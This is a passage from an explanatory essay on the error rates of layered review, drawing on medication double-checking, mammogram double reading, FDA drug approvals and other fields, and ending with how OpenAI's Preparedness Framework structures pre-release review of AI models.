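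The effect can be large. In the bell-curve model with a cost ratio of 60, an ordinary reviewer working alone should approve only 5% of unsafe releases, even though this means holding 30% of acceptable ones. If a senior reviewer with the usual error rates of 0.05 checks the approvals, the ordinary reviewer's verdict matters only for releases the senior reviewer would approve. The ordinary reviewer should therefore judge each release as if the senior reviewer had already approved it, which raises the starting odds that it is acceptable from 19:1 to 361:1. At those odds, the ordinary reviewer's best cut-off means approving 41% of unsafe releases and holding only 3% of acceptable ones.

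The combined rates are then 0.021 and 0.077, and the weighted error total is 13.5, compared with 16.8 if the ordinary reviewer had kept the usual rates of 0.20 and 0.10. The senior reviewer has to read about 94 releases per hundred instead of 86.5. An organisation therefore shouldn't treat a rise in the first reviewer's *a* as proof of carelessness. It should also look at *h*, which falls sharply when a reviewer becomes more lenient but much less, or not at all, when they become less careful.

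In 1988 Sah and Stiglitz gave a condition under which reviewers would not change their behaviour. Each reviewer gets one clue, favourable or unfavourable, and can follow it or do the opposite. Following the clue is best if it is favourable for at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones, and at least one of these shares is not exactly half. This is true whatever the other reviewers do and however many approvals the committee requires. The ordinary reviewer, with shares of 90% and 20%, easily meets the condition. The result also holds for reviews in sequence if changing a vote has little effect on the cost of later reviews.

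But a reviewer with a single yes-or-no clue has no cut-off to move. Sah and Stiglitz also left out the option of approving regardless of the clue, because an organisation would do better to remove a reviewer who did that, although a reviewer already on the panel can still choose it.

### Approving against one's own evidence

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why someone might vote against their own evidence. They studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, which are like review panels that must be unanimous to release. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who takes this into account may reason that the others must have seen evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite having seen evidence of innocence.

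Suppose three ordinary reviewers each have a veto, the cost ratio is 20, and one of them sees signs of danger. Their hold matters only if the other two approve. If the others follow their own evidence, the odds that the release is acceptable in that case are

19 × ⅛ × 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 48 to 1

These odds are better than 20 to 1, so the reviewer should approve. But if every reviewer always approved, approvals would carry no information and the argument would fail. In equilibrium, reviewers who see danger approve just often enough to bring the odds down to 20 to 1, which is 14% of the time with three reviewers and 59% with seven.

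| Panel in which everyone has a veto, cost ratio 20 | False approvals / false holds if reviewers follow their own evidence | False approvals / false holds if they reason from being decisive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three ordinary reviewers | 0.008 / 0.27 | 0.031 / 0.24 |
| Seven ordinary reviewers | 0.00001 / 0.52 | 0.062 / 0.25 |

Adding four reviewers now makes both errors more common. The unanimity rule is mainly at fault. With three reviewers, strategic voting lowers the weighted total from 26.5 to 25.5, because unanimity is too strict for a cost ratio of 20. Majority voting among three reviewers would have a total of 13.1, and the reviewers would have no reason to vote against their evidence.

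Two-stage review can have the same effect. If an ordinary reviewer sees danger but the senior reviewer would approve, the odds are 45 to 1 that the release is safe. At a cost ratio of 20, the ordinary reviewer should therefore pass everything on and leave the decision to the senior reviewer, who does better alone at that ratio.

The argument assumes that reviewers share a goal, know each other's error rates, make independent mistakes and vote without discussing the release. It also assumes that they care only about the outcome. A reviewer who would hate to have their name on a dangerous release has a reason to hold it apart from the outcome.

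*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) is a reply that changes the model to allow mistrials and discussion before the vote. It finds general conditions under which jurors do best to vote sincerely, and unanimity then beats every other rule. Discussion helps because reviewers no longer have to guess what the others saw. If three ordinary reviewers with a cost ratio of 20 share their evidence honestly, they will all vote to release whenever at least two of them have favourable evidence. Their error rates are then 0.104 and 0.028, the same as under majority rule. This works only if they have similar views of the costs, because a reviewer who badly wants the launch to go ahead may keep quiet about a worrying result.

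Feddersen later became interested in whether voting rules give people a reason to talk. He told Chen for *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

People sometimes vote strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports on groups of three or six who voted under majority rule or unanimity, with or without prior discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well, so the error rates in the table are best read as a warning about large panels with vetoes.

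### How much effort the structure can lose

Reduced effort has no such justification. How much harm it does depends on who relaxes.

Suppose a senior reviewer works alone and the organisation adds an ordinary reviewer in front. The combined false-approval rate is *a*₁ × 0.05, which stays below 0.05 until *a*₁ reaches 1. Even a very careless first reviewer therefore prevents some false approvals, provided the senior reviewer stays as careful as before. But the first reviewer also adds false holds. If *h*₁ stays at 0.10, adding them is worthwhile only if

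*a*₁ < 1 − 36.1 / *c*

At a cost ratio of 60 the limit is 0.40, twice the ordinary reviewer's usual rate. At 100 it is 0.64.

If the organisation starts with an ordinary reviewer alone and adds a senior one to check approvals, the first reviewer's care can fall much further before the check stops helping. Even if the first reviewer approved every unsafe release, the combined false-approval rate would be 0.05, a quarter of the ordinary reviewer's rate when working alone. With false holds included, the senior check remains worthwhile however high *a*₁ rises, as long as the cost ratio is above 5.7.

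The greater risk to the organisation is that the senior reviewer relaxes because someone has already looked. If the ordinary reviewer's miss rate is 0.20, the pair lets out fewer unsafe releases than a fully attentive senior reviewer alone only if *a*₂ is below 0.25. If the ordinary reviewer's miss rate has risen to 0.40, *a*₂ must be below 0.125.

In parallel review, both reviewers can become less careful at the same time because each relies on the other. If two ordinary reviewers can each veto a release, and their individual false-approval rates rise from 0.20 to 0.40, their combined rate rises from 0.04 to 0.16. At about 0.45 each, the pair approves as many unsafe releases as one attentive ordinary reviewer and still holds back more acceptable ones.

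A slip of that size is realistic. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or together. Those who worked together and expected no individual feedback cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined team results were no better than those of one person. An ordinary reviewer whose catches fell by 25% would stop 60% of unsafe releases instead of 80%, which is the slip to 0.40. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they each monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals.

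In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien tested Sah and Stiglitz's structures directly. Participants judged images of circles that varied in size and position, and had to learn from feedback which ones were worth accepting. After 100 practice trials, they did 200 more, either alone or in pairs. In a hierarchy, where an image needed both people's approval, the same person always went first. The two shared the payoff, gaining a point for each good image they accepted and losing one for each bad one.

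People working alone accepted 17.8% of bad images and rejected 16.0% of good ones. Individuals in the hierarchy accepted 30.0% of the bad images they saw and rejected 16.2% of the good ones. The rational response would have been to accept more bad images but reject only about 9% of good ones. Instead, they accepted more bad images without rejecting fewer good ones, which Christensen and colleagues interpret as reduced effort.

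The individual figures probably exaggerate the drop in effort, because the second person sees only the bad images that fooled the first, and those are harder than average. The pairs' final decisions are a fairer comparison. Pairs accepted 7.7% of bad images and rejected 30.0% of good ones. If both people had behaved as they did alone, those rates would have been 5.9% and 25.8%. The pairs therefore still did worse on both types of error, but by a much smaller margin than in the individual figures.

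Christensen and colleagues also assigned the two roles at random for each image, and individual accuracy fell less. They suggest that people who don't know their role find it harder to rely on their partner. But the pairs' final error rates, 7.8% and 28.9%, hardly changed, so the result is weak evidence for rotating reviewers.

Reviewers can become less attentive when they share work with a machine, as they can with a colleague. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment in which people who inspected for defects alongside a robot were less attentive than people who worked alone, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. They may have looked at the information without consciously processing it. A release reviewer who receives clean automated test results could do the same.

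### Double-checking medication

For decades, hospitals have asked nurses to double-check medicines, and researchers have studied how they do it. In an independent check, two nurses separately check the order, the dose and the patient's details. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug and the dose.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave medicines with single checking and with independent double-checking, in random order, and the researchers planted errors for them to find. Nurses caught 66.3% of errors with single checking and 77.7% with double-checking. If two nurses each caught 66.3% and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 89%, so the pairs achieved only about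 half of that gain. Mistakes that both nurses were likely to make could account for part of the shortfall.

Loss of effort probably accounts for some of it too. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking didn't help them catch more errors. They caught 67.0% in pairs and 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses caught 82.5% in pairs and 63.2% alone. Independent checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers argue against making double checks mandatory everywhere in a Hospital + Healthcare commentary, *Outdated, overused and ineffective*.

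Independent checks are rare in ordinary hospital work. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the hospital required an independent double check. Only 1.0% got one, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies. Another 92.5% got a primed check, and the rest got an incomplete check or none. Doses with an independent or primed check had 72 errors per hundred, and the others had 71. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

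At the same hospital, some medicines didn't require a second check. Nurses asked for one anyway about a quarter of the time, and those doses had 29 errors per hundred, compared with 37 for the rest. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have chosen to, although the doses they chose may have differed in other ways.

The wider evidence is mixed. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses in a simulation but still missed many. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) found no difference in error rates or patient harm when a unit dropped most of its mandatory checks. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 1998 study in which an independent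 check caught 95% of dispensing errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to prefer double checks to single ones. Only three of those studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the rest provide little evidence about which kind works.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of working more directly, in an experiment outside medicine. It had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it critically, and release review mostly requires critical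 analysis.

### Deference and launch dates

A second reviewer who knows the first verdict may accept it even when the evidence contradicts it. Disagreeing is harder when the first reviewer is more senior. In interviews covered by *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones, and new graduates checked less when senior colleagues skipped the check. Nurses also said they were more likely to check when they had less confidence in their colleagues.

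Deference makes the order of the reviewers matter. If the senior reviewer goes first and the ordinary reviewer accepts half of the senior's approvals without checking, the ordinary reviewer's false-approval rate on those releases rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The combined rate is then 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, three times what it would be without deference. Putting the ordinary reviewer first avoids this, provided they don't already know what the senior reviewer thinks. But if the senior reviewer then accepted half of the ordinary reviewer's approvals without checking, the combined rate would rise to 0.105, the nuclear handbook's figure for high dependence.

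Going along with a senior colleague can be reasonable in a single case, but it does harm when the organisation counts the second approval as new evidence. In the running example, two independent approvals raise the odds that a release is acceptable to about 1,625 to 1. If the ordinary reviewer just copied the senior one, the odds are only 361 to 1, and an organisation with a cost ratio of 1,000 that counted both approvals would release something it should have held.

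A launch date can influence both reviewers at once. Suppose it makes every hold seem twice as bad to them, and they adjust their cut-offs to match. The ordinary reviewer's *a* rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the senior reviewer's from 0.05 to 0.076, so the combined false-approval rate more than doubles, from 0.01 to 0.023. Because false holds fall, the change is easy to mistake for greater efficiency.

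Lack of time can also turn a second check into a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's wards, describes how a rule requiring two signatures led to primed checks. Nurses lacked the staff and time for independent checks, and some thought them pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Reviewers could easily think the same way about a slightly updated AI model.

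### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for deference is to have reviewers record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, as some breast-screening programmes do with mammograms. Reviewers can still share evidence afterwards. In parallel review, verdicts are independent in this way by definition. In two-stage review, the second reviewer can infer that the first approved any release that arrives. The organisation can hide this by also sending the second reviewer the releases that the first one held, but that adds as many as 13.5 senior reviews per hundred submissions.

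Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons makes it harder to approve a release without reading the file. But if this takes 15 minutes per release, a reviewer with 100 hours for 100 releases would spend a quarter of that time writing. The reasons can also anchor the next reviewer, who should therefore see them only after recording a verdict.

Seeded test cases, which are planted to help estimate error rates, also make individual feedback possible. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the prospect of such feedback restored people's effort. ECRI lists a study that planted errors in medication carts and pharmacy orders. Test cases that reviewers can't tell from real submissions are hard to make and take up review time. Adding 5 unsafe test cases to 100 real submissions also raises the share of unsafe files from 5% to 9.5%, and reviewers who adjust to this will hold back more releases that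 are acceptable.

An organisation can also record each reviewer's dissent, with reasons, and show it to whoever makes the final decision. This lets a junior reviewer disagree without having to win the argument. But reviewers may start to protect themselves, especially if the organisation consults the record only after something has gone wrong. If fear of blame makes a false approval feel twice as bad to an ordinary reviewer, their *a* falls from 0.20 to 0.12, but their *h* rises from 0.10 to 0.17, which adds almost 7 false holds for every hundred submissions. Checking some of the holds as well as the bad approvals would give reviewers a reason to avoid both mistakes.

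## Measured results in medicine, drug approval, patents, investment and software

Few organisations can count their own false approvals and false holds. Researchers who study medication checks plant errors to get around this, and the organisers of the AAAI conference had to estimate how many good papers they had rejected. Breast-cancer screening programmes can count theirs more easily. Two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for hundreds of thousands of women, and within a few years the programmes learn which women had cancer.

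### How screening programmes read mammograms

A reader, usually a radiologist, either clears a woman until her next routine screen or recalls her for more tests. Clearing a woman who has cancer is a false approval, and recalling a healthy woman is a false hold. Doctors report a reader's sensitivity, which is 1 − *a*, and specificity, which is 1 − *h*.

Further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer. Missed cancers take longer to find, so researchers wait two or three years and count the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next one. Not all of these are reading mistakes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only about 20–30% of interval cancers turn out to have looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. A programme's measured *a* therefore includes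 tumours that a careful reader could easily have missed, or that had not yet appeared.

Single reading leaves the decision to one person, while double reading involves two and needs a rule for disagreements. The Dutch programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, which is the either-can-block rule. English centres use arbitration, where a third reader or a small group settles each disagreement. If the readers are equally able and don't influence each other, a single arbitrator gives the same decisions as a majority vote of three readers.

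### What a second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms for about two years. The second reader did not know what the first had decided. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

The second reader caused 530 more false alarms and found 82 more cancers, or about 6.5 false alarms for each cancer. Apart from the reader's time, this is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 6.5 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The threshold is low even though fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, because these readers rarely recall healthy women. The second reader added false alarms for about 0.5% of healthy women, whereas the ordinary reviewer in the running example holds 10% of acceptable releases.

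The same counts show how often the two readers missed the same cancers. Doctors diagnosed 866 cancers among these women, either through screening or between screens. First readers had missed 250 of them, or 29%. Equally good second readers whose mistakes were independent would have missed 29% of those 250. They missed 168, or 67%. The method that Yang and Park used for nuclear plants turns this into a dependence weight:

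*w* = (0.67 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.54

This dependence is slightly above the nuclear handbook's "high" level, although neither reader influenced the other. Much of it probably comes from the images, since neither reader can find a tumour that the X-ray doesn't show. The false alarms also overlapped, which reduced the number of healthy women recalled. The two readers recalled 2.9% of healthy women, whereas independent readers would have recalled about 4.7%.

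The table lists the Dutch figures, calculated from these counts, alongside two other comparisons. The Danish figures come from 257,671 mammograms in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. The third pair comes from the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), which pooled three studies from when mammograms were on film. Follow-up differed between places, so each row can be compared only with the other row for the same place.

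| Place | Structure | Cancers missed (*a*) | Healthy women recalled (*h*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Netherlands | First reader alone | 0.29 | 0.024 |
| Southern Netherlands | Two readers, either can recall | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| Southern Denmark | First reader alone | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| Southern Denmark | Two readers with arbitration | 0.26 | 0.021 |
| Three film studies | One reader | 0.25 | 0.05 |
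| Three film studies | Two readers with consensus or arbitration | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Under the Dutch rule, the second reader lowers *a* and raises *h*, as the formulas predict. With arbitration, Danish programmes missed far fewer cancers without more false alarms. The formulas correctly predict the direction of these effects but not their size. If three readers as good as the Danish first reader made independent mistakes and decided by majority, they would miss 30% of cancers and recall only 0.14% of healthy women. The real teams missed fewer cancers than that and recalled about 15 times as many healthy women. Both differences would be explained if arbitrators recalled women when in doubt, but only the extra recalls would be explained if the same harmless features misled several readers.

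*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 centres in England. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration cut the recall rate to 4.08%, lower than if the first readers had decided alone. The second reader alone spotted 627, or about 9%, of the 7,055 cancers the centres detected. Arbitration takes little extra time because readers seldom disagree. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues found in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021) that readers disagreed about roughly 3.4% of women in a larger set of English data from the same trial.

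The European Commission's experts also looked at studies that counted cancers and recalls without estimating sensitivity. Per 100,000 mammograms, double reading with consensus or arbitration found 37 more cancers but produced 443 more false alarms, although the uncertainty range for false alarms included a small decrease. The experts noted that double reading helped more when readers had less experience. When both readers read many mammograms each year, it increased recalls and false alarms. A second reviewer may therefore add least when an organisation's best people already do the first review.

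These results could overstate the second reader's usefulness for two reasons. First, the "single reader" in the Dutch, Danish and English data is the first of two, who knew that someone else would look. A reader working alone might be more careful, as Coolen and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the extra cancers were milder on average. In England, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 22.0% of the others. Some early cancers would never have harmed the patient, and finding them leads to needless treatment. An organisation that adds a second release reviewer should likewise record the severity of the extra problems that reviewer finds, because a count alone doesn't distinguish borderline problems from disasters.

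### Hiding the first verdict

Cooper and colleagues analysed data on 1,119,191 women from English screening centres, which can choose to hide the first reader's verdict from the second. The verdict was hidden for about a third of the women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing the verdict and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the verdict made almost no difference. Among these cleared women, second readers recalled an estimated 2.33% of those at their first screen without seeing the verdict and 2.32% after seeing it.

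Second readers in England seem to copy alarms but not all-clears. Copying an alarm does harm because the two readers then agree, so the case often never reaches the arbitrators, who would have dismissed many such alarms. Centres recalled 3.96% of women when they hid the first reader's verdict from the second, and 4.16% when they didn't. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 82.4% and 82.6%.

The difference is small, and hiding the first reader's verdict may explain only part of it. First readers also recalled fewer women when their verdict was hidden from the second reader, even though they had no earlier verdict to copy. The centres that hid the verdict may have had better readers. The result was similar in the six centres that used both methods, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

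Cooper and colleagues also describe an earlier Dutch comparison with a much larger effect. Sensitivity was 83.1% when second readers could not see the first verdict and 75.5% when they could, so about 45% more cancers were missed when they could see it. False alarms were also less common when they could see it, at 2.2% of screens instead of 2.6%. Either reader could recall a woman, so the second verdict mattered only when the first reader had cleared her, and copying the first reader's recalls could not have caused the extra misses. If the two groups of readers and women were otherwise alike, second readers who saw an all-clear must have looked less carefully or been more reluctant to disagree.

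Two-stage release review is closer to the Dutch case, because the second reviewer's verdict matters only for releases that the first approved. The Dutch result suggests that the second reviewer may defer to those approvals, but the English readers showed no sign of deferring to all-clears. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer is therefore a sensible precaution, though the benefit could be anywhere from nothing to a large share of the second reviewer's value.

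Seniority affects how much readers defer. In northeast Scotland, second readers can choose whether to look at the first verdict. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms there and found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than they were. Pairs with an agreement score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) sent 36 fewer cases per thousand to arbitration than pairs with a score of 0.4. This could look like efficiency, but the researchers could not tell whether pairs who agreed more also missed more cancers. They found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but had no data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

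### Letting an AI score decide who gets two readers

In all these programmes, every woman's mammogram gets two readings. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could choose which mammograms needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

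Lång and colleagues describe the procedure in their interim report. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the mammogram unaided and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In both arms of the trial, second readers could see the first verdict, and readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting. A radiologist always made the final decision.

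In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231), or about 1.16 per woman instead of 2.08. Radiologists in the AI group did not call more consensus meetings, although the researchers had worried that people reading alone would want more support.

The saving was possible because the score separated women by cancer risk so well. About 7% of women in the AI group had a score of 10, and they accounted for 85% of the cancers radiologists detected in that group. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, single readers found only six cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same saving in the whole trial as in the interim analysis.

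| Final results | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*a* fell from 0.262 to 0.195 and *h* stayed at 0.015, while reviewers did just over half the usual work. No other result in this section combines better accuracy with such a large saving in time.

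The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it depends on how many cancers doctors know about. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI support, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, roughly 82 versus 93. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones must have counterparts in the other group that nobody diagnosed during the follow-up. Some of those will cause symptoms later, which would mean that AI support found their counterparts early, but others might never do harm. The details from Hernström and colleagues are fairly reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, mainly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and about half of the increase in early, non-invasive cancers was high-grade.

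Interval cancers are the more direct measure of what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but chance could explain the difference, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

MASAI compared two whole procedures, so it can't show which part helped. The AI system's risk score determined which mammograms got a second reader, but radiologists also saw the score and the areas the system had marked as suspicious. Lång and colleagues intended the score to influence radiologists, and expected fewer false alarms on mammograms with low scores and fewer missed cancers on those with high scores. Under the bell-curve model, radiologists should shift their cut-off in this way when the starting odds change. Because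 the first reader had AI help, the trial doesn't support dropping the second reader from low-risk cases without that help. All the reading also took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Older software had done less well. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* includes a 2008 study in which one reader with detection software found almost as many cancers as two readers (7.02 and 7.06 per thousand) but recalled 3.9% of women instead of 3.4%, which meant more false alarms.

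A release-review team copying MASAI would need a score that sorts releases by risk as well as the trial's AI system sorted mammograms. The system's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, and their database included annotations of over 10,000 cancers. No AI developer has thousands of past unsafe releases to learn from, so the team could not be sure that the releases losing their second reviewer really were low-risk.

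### Overruled reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specialists in medicine, statistics, safety and other fields review each new drug, and agency leaders decide whether to approve it. A specialist's objection doesn't block approval, unlike a first reviewer's hold in two-stage review. The process is closer to one in which a senior reviewer sees every case and the other reviewers' opinions.

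MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, examined the files that the agency published on all 174 new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015. In 42 of the files, reviewers or leaders disagreed on some point, such as which patients should get the drug or what the safety warnings should say. In 12 files, or 7%, they disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all. Most of the objections to approval came from lower-ranking staff. Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of the six such disagreements they were involved in, and division directors opposed it in one of nine.

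The sample exaggerates this pattern because the agency publishes such files only for drugs it approves, which excludes cases where a director agreed with an objection and refused the drug. The sample also excludes disagreements that nobody wrote down.

An overruled objection is also weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose that in the running example the senior reviewer's verdict is final even when the ordinary reviewer objects. About 10% of approved releases would then go out over an objection, and about 98% of those would be acceptable, because most of an ordinary reviewer's holds are false alarms. A well-run system could therefore produce a figure of about 7%. Finding out whether the FDA's leaders were right would require following the 12 drugs and comparing them with drugs that nobody had opposed. MacGregor and colleagues did not check for later safety warnings, and the benefits and harms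 of a refused drug mostly stay unknown. They counted disagreements within one review structure and did not compare it with another.

For 11 of the 12 drugs, the approval came with a requirement for further study or a plan to manage the risks. A reviewer's objection can thus affect the terms of an approval even when it does not prevent one, which may be the more useful finding for a release team.

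The FDA also asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 207 votes on initial approvals between 2010 and 2021. The agency's decision differed from the vote in 25 cases. It approved 20 drugs after a negative vote and never approved five that had a positive one. Yet *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of many studies, concludes that when the agency disagrees with its advisers, it is usually more cautious than they are. The studies may differ in what they count as a disagreement. For instance, an approval years after a negative vote could rest on new trial results that the committee had asked for.

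The same review describes better evidence on deadlines. A 1992 law introduced the agency's current review deadlines. Afterwards, approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and these approvals were associated with more safety problems after the drugs reached the market. This fits the earlier calculation in which a launch date makes reviewers more lenient, but haste may not be the only cause, because the drugs approved last may also be the hardest to judge. Unlike the counts of disagreements, this research tracks the harm that followed approval. It can't show how many good drugs the agency would have held up with more time.

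### What patents, investment and software can reveal

The US Patent Office introduced two-stage review of business-method patents in 2000 by adding a second review of applications that an examiner had already decided to allow. Comparing the share of applications that became patents before and after the change doesn't show whether the second review improved decisions, because a second reviewer of approvals can only lower that share, whether their judgment is good or bad.

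In the running example, a fall in the approval rate would be weak evidence that a second review works. When a senior reviewer checks an ordinary reviewer's approvals, the number of releases approved drops from 86.5 to 81.3 per hundred. Of the 5.2 additional holds, about 4.3 are acceptable releases and just under 1 is unsafe. Holding 6% of the ordinary reviewer's approvals at random would produce the same drop but catch almost no unsafe releases. To distinguish the senior reviewer's decisions from random holds, an organisation has to examine a sample of the releases that reviewer stopped.

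In investment, outsiders can see how both purchases and rejections turned out, because a share that a fund declines to buy still has a public price. In 2012 Csaszar used mutual funds to test Sah and Stiglitz's ideas, and Csaszar and Eklund cite that work as evidence that the way an organisation combines its members' judgments changes what it chooses. However, each fund picks its own structure, and a fund that requires several managers to agree may also hire different kinds of managers, so a difference in results between funds need not come from the rule.

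Software companies that require outside approval for each change can quickly count failures among the changes that go live, but they rarely learn what a rejected change would have done. It is also hard to tell cause from effect in surveys that compare companies with and without outside approval, because a company may have added the approval step after a run of failures. Software companies make many small changes and can undo most of them, so they could send a random half to an outside approver and compare failures and delays between the two halves, which an organisation with a few large releases a year can't do.

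## How AI companies and governments arrange pre-release review

AI developers publish detailed accounts of how they approve models, but they do not publish how often their reviewers are wrong. The accounts make fairly clear who reviews a model, when, and whether that person's objection can stop the release. Most of the steps companies describe are advisory, so someone else can release the model over the reviewer's objection.

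### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, and needs safeguards while still in development.

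The framework covers every frontier model (one of the company's most capable) that OpenAI plans to offer to outside users. It also covers agents for internal use if they are much more capable than earlier ones, and big changes in access to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. Smaller updates usually need no new review. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, decides whether a model is covered when that isn't clear. If the group wrongly treated a dangerous update as minor, the update would skip the rest of the process and wouldn't count towards any later reviewer's *a*.

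OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. For each test, staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

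Staff then write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends safeguards. If the scores stayed below the preset levels, the group can decide that the model hasn't crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

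Deep dives resemble the second stage of a two-stage review, but the group can clear a model with low scores without one. It asks for a deep dive when it wants more evidence, which may be because a test raised a flag. Suppose the automated tests are as accurate as the ordinary reviewer in the running example, deep dives are as accurate as the senior reviewer, and OpenAI runs a deep dive after every flag and at no other time. This matches the arrangement in which only holds go to the senior reviewer, so the false-approval rate is 0.24, compared with 0.01 if a deep dive followed every clean result.

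OpenAI can lower that rate by making the first step strict. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, states that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In the earlier calculation, a strict first reviewer who forwarded every hold brought the false-approval rate down to 0.069. The comparison is rough, because crossing a threshold leads to a demand for safeguards and not directly to a hold. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests work, which should catch some of the remaining mistakes.

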